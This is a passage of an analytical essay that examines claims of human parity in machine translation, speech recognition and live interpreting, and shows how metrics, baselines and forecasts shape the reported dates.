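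The measure has three strengths. Translators don't have to turn their opinion into a number, and an error that takes a minute to untangle counts for more than one they can fix at a glance. The sample is also very large. Vashee, Translated's "language technology evangelist", complained in *The Unending Quest for Human Parity MT* that most parity claims rest on "laughably small samples" of 100 or 200 sentences. Translated's data cover more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, according to the company's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*.

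The way Translated selects those edits is a bigger problem, because it can hide progress. Translated leaves out sentences that nobody edited, sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, and jobs for large customers. Suppose half of all sentences need correcting, at 3 seconds per word, and the other half take only 1 second per word to check. Time to Edit is then 3 seconds, but the average over all sentences is 2. If a better machine cuts the share that needs correcting to a fifth, and those sentences still take 3 seconds per word, the average falls to 1.4 but Time to Edit stays at 3.

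The selection also makes the 1-second target strange. That target comes from human translations that needed no editing, while the machine's average includes only sentences that were edited. A machine as good as a colleague could therefore still average more than 1 second. A fairer target would be the time professionals take to correct sentences in which a colleague made a mistake.

Other things changed over the years besides the quality of the drafts. The translators first used Google's older statistical system, then its neural one, and then mostly Translated's own ModernMT, which learns from their corrections. Translated considers the effect of changes in its editing software and its translators negligible, because the time spent checking perfect translations and the number of errors in the finished work both stayed stable. That is decent evidence that the translators didn't start reading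 faster or caring less, but they may have become better at correcting machine output with practice, or customers may have sent easier texts.

### Testing the straight line

Translated describes the decline in editing time since 2014 as "surprisingly linear" and expects editing time to reach 1 second if the trend continues. *Machine translation is almost a solved problem*, a late-2024 *Economist* article carried by the *Hindustan Times*, adds values of 3 seconds for 2017 and 2 seconds for 2022. These cover ten languages, while the company's own account covers six.

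With $t$ as the number of years since 2015, a straight line through 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022 is

$$T(t) = 3.5 - \frac{1.5}{7}\,t$$

But one could equally assume that only the time above the 1-second minimum shrinks, by the same proportion each year. That part fell from 2.5 seconds to 1, or to 40% of its starting value, in seven years:

$$T(t) = 1 + 2.5 \times 0.4^{\,t/7}$$

| Year | Straight line | Levelling off |
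|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 s | 3.5 s |
| 2017 | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| 2022 | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 2027 | 0.9 s | 1.5 s |
| 2032 | −0.1 s | 1.3 s |

Both curves fit the reported 3 seconds in 2017 and differ by at most 0.2 seconds before 2022, but their forecasts then diverge. The straight line reaches 1 second around 2027, while the other curve is still at 1.1 seconds in 2039. The company has far more data than these three values, so it may be right that the decline was linear until 2022. But the decline has to slow at some point, since the line would otherwise reach zero in 2031. It is most likely to slow near the minimum, where the forecast assumes it stays linear.

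The predicted date has shifted slightly. The Next Web gave about five years from January 2023, and in late 2024 Translated's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, predicted 1 second within two years. Newer values would test this, but they are hard to find. In March 2026, OKDIARIO still gave "closer to 2 seconds" as the current figure, but this is probably the 2022 value repeated, so it isn't evidence that the decline has stalled. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* still describes the decline as linear.

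Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) proposes a different measure for the company's latest system, the share of translations that at least two of three professionals approve for professional use. An earlier version of Lara scored 65% on this measure, compared with 54% to 58% for its competitors, according to Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*. Those comparisons include only machines, so they don't show how many of a human translator's sentences would have passed. Unbabel, a Lisbon company, included human translators in an MQM test of its own system. Hindustan Times reports that translators fluent in both languages and expert in the subject narrowly beat the machine.

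All these results come from companies that profit if customers believe them. The *Lara 3 Overview* advises buyers to ask what a speaker's "business model rewards them for saying" and to apply the same scrutiny to its own comparisons.

### Editing speed at another company

Independent evidence on editing speed comes from Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, who analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists had translated for the agency TranslateMedia between 2019 and mid-2021. A second linguist checked every translation, whether the first had worked from scratch or corrected a machine's draft. The table shows the range for the middle half of jobs, with her words per hour converted into seconds per word:

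| Task | Words per hour | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 330–820 | 4.4–10.9 |
| Correcting a machine's draft | 530–1,440 | 2.5–6.8 |
| Checking a human translation | 1,200–3,870 | 0.9–3.0 |
| Checking a corrected machine draft | 1,990–5,540 | 0.6–1.8 |

Translated's values are all towards the fast end of these ranges, presumably because of the sentences it leaves out and the translators it selects. The range for checking human work matters most for the parity forecast. Checking usually takes at least about one second per word, and many jobs took two or three times as long. Against a benchmark of 2 seconds, Translated's machine drafts would already have reached parity in 2022. The two companies' figures aren't comparable enough to say that they did, but the date of the "singularity" depends on which checking speed is used as the benchmark.

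On average, correcting a machine's draft was 66% faster than translating from scratch. Results ranged from 130% faster for English into French to 7% slower for English into Swedish. For English into Polish, correcting drafts was 18% faster across all jobs. After Terribile removed extreme values, some of them faster than anyone can read, it was 4% slower in the remaining 89% of jobs. Some of the overall gain may also be due to the choice of texts, because the agency's managers decided which jobs to send for machine translation and tended to pick well-structured, repetitive ones.

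The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. The second linguist was supposed to apply the same standard to all work, yet checked machine-based translations considerably faster. Terribile suggests that these translations may have been better, that the texts may have been easier, or that linguists may take less care with work they regard as inferior. Timing data alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and that includes Translated's data.

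Some agencies use the number of characters changed as a substitute for editing time, and pay translators by it. Terribile found that this number did not correlate strongly with speed, which supports Translated's preference for measuring time directly.

### Corrections to Wikipedia articles

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit organisation, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles. A language model writes the draft, and a translator is supposed to check every sentence against the original and its citations. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), OKA's founder, John Zimmerman, reports a study of 119 articles in ten language pairs from late 2025. The translators changed 27% of the machine's text before publication. Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems the machine had introduced, and the rest improved on weaknesses in the original article. Of the errors, 5%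 to 6% altered the meaning.

That last figure is a share of the errors, not of the sentences, so an article with 40 errors would contain about two that changed the meaning. An encyclopedia can't ignore two false statements per article, and Zimmerman concludes that "you cannot publish this output unreviewed".

The study is useful because it shows what kind of work remains, which ratings and editing times don't. But it counts only the errors that translators noticed, and it has no human baseline. An editor would change some of a colleague's draft too, so the 27% figure doesn't show how far the machine is from a human translator. The study covers 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article, but the post gives no time for translating without a draft, so it isn't clear how much time the machine saved.

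OKA's translators missed some errors. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes how Wikipedia editors noticed mistakes in the published translations. Zimmerman accepts that some articles had fabricated citations and that some translators clearly hadn't read their own output. In the most serious case, a translator had added content that wasn't in the original and cited a page about something else. He says that well under 1% of the 10,000 published articles were flagged. The share with errors may be higher, since errors that nobody looks for aren't flagged.

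### Errors that fluent text hides

Clumsy phrasing in a machine's draft can help the person checking it, because it suggests a possible error and prompts them to look at the original. When every sentence reads well, a wrong one doesn't stand out, and the checker can find it only by comparing each sentence with the source, which is slow and dull.

Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, which draws on a BBC report, gives examples from professional translators. Carol Bereuter, who specialises in medicine, saw a machine translation in which the symbol for "micro" had become "milli", making the dose a thousand times too high. She thinks such errors have become much harder to spot because the text around them now sounds natural. Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, found that "Madame X, épouse Y" (Mrs X, married to Y) had become a sentence about X marrying Y. Both wrong versions are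 good English. François Yvon, a machine translation researcher at the French research agency CNRS, says the real breakthrough will come when systems can also show users where a translation is uncertain.

This evidence is testimony from a few experienced people, not an experiment, but the mechanism is plausible and could have a large effect. Translated reports that its machine drafts had about 50 errors per thousand words and about 10 after a first review, a reduction of roughly 80%. If a better machine made 20 errors per thousand words but reviewers caught only half of them, the reviewed text would still have 10.

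Hidden errors also distort the use measures. An editor who overlooks "milli" finishes sooner and changes less, so both Time to Edit and the share of changed text improve because of the missed error. According to Таралеж's *Ерата на AI*, a Bulgarian article on the same BBC report, Zimmerman says that drafts needed substantial reworking two or three years ago and now often need almost no stylistic changes. This saves editors work, but errors of meaning may not have fallen at the same rate. To find out, a company would have to plant known errors in some drafts and count how many its editors catch.

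### Readers of translated novels

Fiction scored higher than any other kind of text at WMT in 2025, but the raters there were looking for errors sentence by sentence. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to read the openings of 15 recent novels as they would at home. Five novels came from each of French, Polish and Japanese, and two people read each one. They read about 8,000 words in the published English translation and the same passage in a machine translation, without being told which was which.

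The machine version was close to the best possible at the time. One language model translated the text in chunks, and two models then criticised and revised the result over several rounds. The human baseline was also strong, since it consisted of published professional literary translations, unlike the ordinary agency work at WMT.

After reading both versions, participants preferred the human one in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%). A day later they compared the two side by side in passages of about 300 words and preferred the human one in 522 of 772 (68%). Only the second result is statistically significant, mainly because it is based on many more judgements. The two shares are similar, so the results don't show that close reading made the preference much stronger. With only 30 comparisons, the true share in the first test could be anywhere from 44% to 80%, so that result isn't evidence of parity.

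| Group | Passages in which readers preferred the machine |
|---|---|
| From French | 32% |
| From Japanese | 34% |
| From Polish | 31% |
| Lowest share for a single book | 4% |
| Highest share for a single book | 88% |

Readers' preferences varied greatly with the book but almost not at all with the original language. Both readers of *Hooked: A Novel of Obsession* consistently preferred the machine translation, which may reflect a weak human translation as much as a good machine one.

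Readers also highlighted wording they found especially good or poor. They marked 43 words per thousand as poor in the human versions and 101 in the machine versions. Poor wording was also more concentrated in the machine versions. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine passages, compared with 12% of the human ones, so a short sample could easily give a misleading impression of a machine-translated novel. Many readers would still have been content with the machine version. They gave it one of the top two marks for willingness to keep reading 54% of the time, compared with 66% for the human version.

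Readers could not reliably tell the two versions apart, and after reading both they correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases. Some relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as that it overuses dashes or avoids swearing. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one. They may have assumed that the better text must be human, or they may have preferred a text because they thought a person had written it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and readers' preferences might differ if a publisher labelled a book as machine-translated.

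Reader preference reflects whether a text holds one's attention for 30 pages, which error marking largely misses. Ferstler and colleagues found that all the automatic metrics they tried favoured the machine versions, so these metrics are no substitute for readers. But the readers had no access to the original, so they couldn't tell if a translation misrepresented the author in good English. Tastes also differ, and the two readers of a book chose the same version in only 6 of the 15 cases. The study is good evidence that strong machine translation still trailed published literary translation in 2026, but with 15 readers and English as the only target language, it is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

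### Live interpreting

Simultaneous interpreters translate while the speaker is still talking, so there is no draft to correct and little time for anyone to notice a mistake. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has made some of the most ambitious claims for machines in this setting. Its 2024 paper *Towards Achieving Human Parity on End-to-end Simultaneous Speech Translation via LLM Agent* describes a system for Chinese and English. Human judges considered 81.3% of the speaker's information successfully conveyed from Chinese to English and 78.0% from English to Chinese, a measure called the "valid information proportion". Commercial and open-source competitors reached at most 35.4% and 41.6% respectively. In 2025 ByteDance reported that the system's successor, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, achieved more than 70% correctness on complex speech, as judged by human interpreters, with a delay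 of about three seconds.

This is a sensible way to measure interpreting, because a listener cares more about getting the information than about elegant wording. But a large lead over other machines doesn't show parity with humans. Human interpreters also leave things out when a speaker talks fast, so 80% could be better or worse than a professional would manage on the same speech. To find out, researchers need to score interpreters on the same recordings in the same way. They also have to decide whether the interpreters may study the speaker's slides in advance and take turns with a colleague, as they normally do at conferences.

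Accuracy and delay also have to be measured in the same test. An interpreter who waits longer hears more of the sentence and makes fewer mistakes, so a machine could match people on accuracy by waiting longer than they do, or on speed by guessing.

A percentage of information conveyed also doesn't measure what happens next in a conversation. Rodríguez Vicente and Vieira (2026), in *AI translators are getting more fluent*, write that fluent speech translation "does not guarantee that people will understand one another". A good interpreter at a doctor's appointment can notice that a patient looks confused and ask the doctor to explain again. A study could test this directly by asking patients to repeat their instructions after appointments with either an interpreter or an app, and comparing how many in each group get the dose right.

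## Why no single date marks the crossing

Word error rates, raters' scores and editing times all measure quality by degree, and people's results vary too, not only machines'. Two professionals who transcribe the same call, for example, will usually make different numbers of errors. Xiong and colleagues opened their 2016 paper by placing speech recognition in line with chess and Go. A chess match ends with a winner, so a computer's victory over the world champion has a clear date, but transcription has no world champion to beat.

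### Overlapping distributions

Suppose that a machine and two professionals transcribe the same 100 passages of 100 words each. The table gives invented error counts per passage:

| Passages | Machine | Average professional | Best professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy ones | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 35 harder ones | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 very hard ones | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Average of all 100 | 4.95 | 5.35 | 3.6 |

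The machine beats the average professional overall and on 95 of the 100 passages. It loses to the best professional overall but does better than them on 60 passages. On the five hardest, it makes four times as many errors as the average professional. Someone building a searchable archive of calls would probably choose the machine, but a court might reject it because of those five passages.

Professionals also differ from one another. If their error rates follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of them that a machine with error rate $m$ beats is

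$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. IBM's three transcribers give rough values for Switchboard. Before a senior colleague checked their work, their error rates had a mean of 5.7% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Afterwards the mean was 5.3% and the standard deviation about 0.26 points. With these values, the formula gives:

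| System | Error on Switchboard | Unchecked professionals beaten | Checked professionals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2016 | 6.6% | 1% | 0% |
| Microsoft, October 2016 | 5.9% | 31% | 1% |
| IBM, March 2017 | 5.5% | 69% | 22% |
| Microsoft, August 2017 | 5.1% | 93% | 78% |
| Capio, January 2018 | 5.0% | 96% | 87% |

Three people are far too few to estimate a spread, so the percentages only illustrate how a machine can pass through the human range over a year or two without any one result standing out. The halfway point came between October 2016 and March 2017 for unchecked work, and between March and August 2017 for checked work.

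The time a machine takes to cross the human range is roughly the width of the range divided by the machine's rate of improvement. The error rates of IBM's transcribers ranged from 5.1% to 6.1%, a width of one point. Between May 2015 and January 2018, the lowest machine error rate fell by about 1.1 points a year, fast enough to cross that range in about 11 months. Over the next three years, it fell by only about 0.2 points a year. If each transcriber's error rate had been one point lower, crossing the range would have taken about five years at this slower rate.

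The width of the human range also depends on the material. Glenn and colleagues found that transcripts of planned speech generally agree with each other more than transcripts of spontaneous speech do. A machine improving at the same rate on both should therefore cross the human range faster on news broadcasts than on telephone calls.

### The dates on Switchboard

Published human error rates for telephone conversation range from 9.6% for quick transcription to 4.1% for the most careful. The table shows the first published system with an error rate below each of these on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test. Each system set a record when it appeared.

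| Human baseline | Human error | First system below it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick transcription (2003 calls) | 9.6% | IBM, 8.0% | May 2015 |
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9% | Microsoft, 5.8% | February 2017 |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | Capio, 5.0% | January 2018 |
| Careful transcription, upper figure (2003 calls) | 4.5% | IBM, 4.3% | May 2021 |
| Careful transcription, lower figure (2003 calls) | 4.1% | None by mid-2022 | – |

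*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2015 system. *The CAPIO 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Han, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2018) reports the 5.0% figure, and *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reports the 4.3%.

Machines took six years to go from 9.6% to 4.5%, and they had still not reached 4.1%. They passed the two baselines that researchers measured on the Switchboard calls themselves only 11 months apart. Even those dates depend on whether a tie counts. Microsoft had already matched its own professional transcribers in October 2016 and IBM's best transcriber in August 2017 (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*). Counting ties would make both dates four or five months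 earlier.

The winning margins in 2017 and 2018 were also only 0.1 points, or about 21 words. Even if errors were independent, any error rate measured on a test this small would have an uncertainty of about 0.3 points from chance. After 2018, machines took well over a year to improve by that much.

The date also depends on whether a combination of several systems counts as one machine. Capio reached a 5.0% error rate by combining five systems, but two of its networks had error rates of 5.9% on their own, even with a neural language model. By May 2021, IBM had reached 4.5% with a single recogniser and added language models. A buyer who could afford to run only one network would therefore have reached parity later than the dates of the record results.

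The first and last baselines in the table are the weakest, because they measure disagreement between transcribers on a different set of calls. The dates are later when machines are tested on those 2003 calls. The system Saon and colleagues described in March 2017 beat the 9.6% baseline for quick transcription, almost two years after the date in the table. An earlier system might have done so unnoticed, since researchers had long neglected these calls. Tüske and colleagues give an error rate of 4.5% for careful human transcription of the same calls. Their own 2021 system had error rates of 5.9% on one part and 7.2% on the other, still well above the human rate.

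CallHome gives the cleanest evidence of a long crossing because all its figures come from the same recordings. Microsoft's system beat the company's professional transcribers there in October 2016, but no machine matched the 6.8% error rate of IBM's best transcriber until Tüske and colleagues' system did in May 2021. The crossing took more than four and a half years, compared with 11 months on Switchboard, mainly because the two groups of human transcribers differed much more in accuracy on CallHome.

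The date on which a forecast of human parity comes true depends on the human baseline. In 2015, Saon and colleagues wrote that human accuracy on Switchboard could be reached "within the next decade", and they put the human error rate at around 4%. Machines matched Microsoft's professionals in less than two years and IBM's best transcriber in less than three. But six years after the forecast, the best published system was still 0.3 points short of the 4% that Saon and colleagues had in mind.

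Translation has no comparable series because WMT changes its texts every year, and often the translation agency too. The ranking of machine and human translations can therefore reverse more than once. In English to Czech, raters scored a machine above the agency's translation in 2018 and below a different agency translation in 2019. Machines presumably did not get worse that year, so such results can only place a crossing within a span of several years.

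### Why the approach looked gradual

Developers reached these error rates through many small gains. Ten improvements that each remove 7% of the remaining errors will halve an error rate, since $0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$. Most of the reported gains were about that size. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, adapting the networks to each speaker removed 5% to 8% of the errors, and a different training objective removed another 7% to 10%. Neural language models brought a larger gain, but it came in several steps. The first lowered the error rate by one percentage point, and none of the others lowered it by more than 0.4.

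IBM's 2015 system followed the same pattern. Its three networks had error rates between 9.9% and 10.4% individually and 9.4% when combined. Retraining two of them jointly lowered the rate to 9.3%, and better language models lowered it to 8.8%, then 8.4%, then 8.0%.

More training data can't explain much of the later progress. In 2015 the IBM group expected that reaching human accuracy would probably take several orders of magnitude more data, but the records up to 2021 came from systems trained on about 2,000 hours of speech, as in 2015. Tüske and colleagues also trained a system on only 300 hours, and its error rate on Switchboard was 5.0%, the same as Capio's with 2,000 hours three years earlier. On CallHome, the smaller training set still led to more errors (10.0% against Capio's 9.1%).

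Small gains produce a gradual crossing only if the range of human baselines is wide compared with each gain. The largest single improvement in the record after 2014 was IBM's drop from 10.4% to 8.0%, or 2.4 points. The human baselines span 5.5 points, so no single system could have passed all of them at once.

Another explanation is that error rates were approaching a floor set by ambiguous speech and faulty references. Tüske and colleagues describe their result as practically reaching the limit of the benchmark. This would explain why progress slowed after 2018, and Faria and colleagues provide a way to test it. When they corrected the reference, the error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell by about 1.7 points. If earlier systems lost the same amount to faulty references, one can subtract 1.7 points from every record:

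| Period | Yearly reduction in official error | Yearly reduction after subtracting 1.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 to January 2018 | 16% | 21% |
| January 2018 to May 2021 | 4% | 7% |

Progress still slows by about two-thirds, so faulty references account for only a small part of the slowdown. They could explain all of the slowdown only if the floor were about 4.2%, which would mean that almost every error the 2021 system made was unavoidable.

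It seems unlikely that progress on Switchboard slowed because error rates had reached the lowest achievable level, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Xiong and colleagues had one network list its 500 best guesses for each utterance. Always picking the guess closest to the reference transcript would have given an error rate of 2.7% on Switchboard. Faria and colleagues got down to 0.18% in a similar exercise with corrected references and a much larger set of alternatives. The right words were therefore nearly always among the candidates. But this method uses the reference to choose, and a machine or a person may be unable to make the same choice from the sound. Progress may also have slowed simply because fewer groups kept working on Switchboard once others had declared parity there.

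In any case, a floor on the error rate can't explain the earlier decline. *Learning string edit distance* reports that recognisers got more than 45% of the words wrong on Switchboard in the summer of 1996. For most of the decline from that level, error rates were much too far above any plausible floor for it to slow progress.

Moving to harder tests makes speech recognition as a whole look permanently unfinished, and may draw attention away from a task just as machines reach human level on it. The recognisers that did badly on Switchboard in 1996 had error rates below 5% on read speech. *A Comparison of Online Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) cites Microsoft's 5.1% error rate on Switchboard alongside rates on meeting recordings of 29.6% with headsets and 52.0% with distant microphones. But the move to harder tests doesn't explain a gradual fall in error rates on one fixed set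 of calls.

Uneven training data spreads the dates further apart. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested recognisers on people who mix English and Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, within a sentence. Eight systems got 33% to 46% of the English words wrong and at least 96.6% of the Yoruba words. Missing accent marks were not the main problem, since ignoring them lowered one Whisper version's overall error rate only from 71.2% to 70.9%. In *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026), several recognisers had error rates between about 38% and 51% on Gulf Arabic call-centre recordings. Neither set of results includes a human baseline, but a listener who speaks both English and Yoruba would surely recognise far more than one Yoruba word in thirty. Recognisers were therefore still far from human parity on this mixed speech eight years after Capio's result.

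For any one test, the evidence favours the explanation that small engineering gains gradually moved systems through a wide range of human scores. The error floor probably contributed to the slow progress near the end on Switchboard, though less than the phrase "limit of the benchmark" implies. For speech recognition in general, harder tests and uneven data add further crossings years apart.

### How surveys word the milestone

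Forecasters have to decide in advance what would count as human level. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, has surveyed machine-learning researchers about this with academic partners. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report the survey of May and June 2016, a few months before Microsoft's speech claim. Four of its 32 milestones concern speech recognition or translation, and between 33 and 42 researchers answered each. The last column gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance:

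| Task | Required standard | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Translate text of most types, between most popular languages | About as good as a fluent bilingual who is unskilled at translation | 2024 |
| Transcribe speech with various accents in a noisy place | As well as a typical human | 2024 |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning it from subtitled films | None stated | 2026 |
| Translate a newly discovered language with the help of one bilingual document | As well as a team of human experts | About 2033 |

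The forecasts for translation are nine years apart, depending on the human standard and on what the machine may learn from. Microsoft's 2018 claim doesn't show whether any of them was right. It covered one type of text in one direction, which is much narrower than the 2024 milestone. But its baseline was a professional translator, a higher standard than an unskilled bilingual.

Machines had probably met the first milestone, as worded in the table, by about 2024 or 2025. By then they often matched or beat agency translations at WMT, and an unskilled bilingual would presumably do worse than an agency. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have tested machines against unskilled bilinguals across many languages. The forecast may therefore have been about right, though researchers still disagree about whether machines have caught up with skilled translators.

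The transcription milestone is harder to judge. The best recent recognisers beat ordinary listeners on English sentences in background noise, and one study found that a Spanish accent affected Whisper and people to a similar degree. The milestone looks close to met if "human speech" means only English, but not if it includes Yoruba. The subtitles milestone has no quality threshold, so a forecaster could call it met as soon as a system produced a rough translation.

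Readers of the survey could easily miss these conditions. The abstract lists translation among the activities in which AI will "outperform humans", and the caption of the main figure describes every milestone as expert or professional performance. But the respondents were predicting when AI would translate about as well as an unskilled person. Someone who read only the abstract would have expected much better translation in 2024 than the respondents had predicted.

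*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that repeated earlier questions after both of Microsoft's claims. Nine researchers gave a median of ten years until machines had an even chance of human-level translation, with answers ranging from one year to 200. For transcribing speech, five researchers gave a median of seven years, and none said less than five. These samples are too small to represent the field, but they show that some researchers did not think the announcements of 2016 and 2018 had settled whether machines had reached human parity.

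AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept all the tasks from 2016, including any they might consider achieved. They defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not it would choose to. This definition adds another possible date, because a task can become feasible before anyone publishes a system for it, and long before customers can use one.

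The format of the question changes the forecast. Half the respondents gave a probability for fixed years, and the other half gave a year for fixed probabilities. When the question was about machines that outperform people at every task, the two formats gave 50% dates 34 and 17 years away. A survey forecast can therefore miss the eventual date by many years for reasons unrelated to speech or translation.

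### The case for a fixed date

One can reasonably object that dating the crossing is easier than all this suggests. Researchers can choose a test, measure a human baseline, publish both, and record the date when a machine beats it. IBM published the 5.1% error rate of its best transcriber in March 2017, and the following January Han and colleagues reported 5.0% and explicitly claimed to surpass human parity as IBM had measured it. The rules were public before the result, and later arguments about what "human" means cannot change the outcome.

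Fixing the baseline in advance also protects developers from critics who raise the standard after every success. IBM's measurement came five months after Microsoft's claim and made the target harder. IBM reported that its own system also missed the new target, which makes it less plausible that IBM raised the standard to deny a competitor its victory. Agreeing on the baseline beforehand would have avoided that suspicion.

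A parity date applies only to the test that produced it. In January 2018, on 2.1 hours of calls between strangers, a combination of recognisers made slightly fewer counted errors than one careful transcriber, whose error rate was 5.1%. On CallHome, the same system's error rate was 9.1% and the transcriber's was 6.8%. Tüske and colleagues, whose system later beat the 5.1% by a much wider margin, attributed their lead partly to the test itself and partly to a human error rate that might be too high. Their results on the 2003 calls support this explanation.

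A better fixed test would use new recordings that nobody can train on, and a panel of professionals instead of the best of three. Its organisers would state in advance how much time the professionals get, how to score contractions and hesitations, and how large a lead or how close a match would count. They could then report several dates, such as when a machine first beat a tenth, half and nine-tenths of the panel. They could also report how often it failed badly on a single passage. A company could pick the date that matches the transcribers it employs.

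Beaver favours broad collections of varied tasks over single benchmarks, partly because real applications still fell short of human parity in 2022, especially for non-native speakers. Such a collection would produce a separate date for each task, and averaging those dates into one would again hide the differences between tasks.

Researchers also have to measure the human baseline first because some transcribers and translators now work with a machine's help. If they wait until a machine seems good enough to compare with people, the human work they collect may be partly machine-produced.
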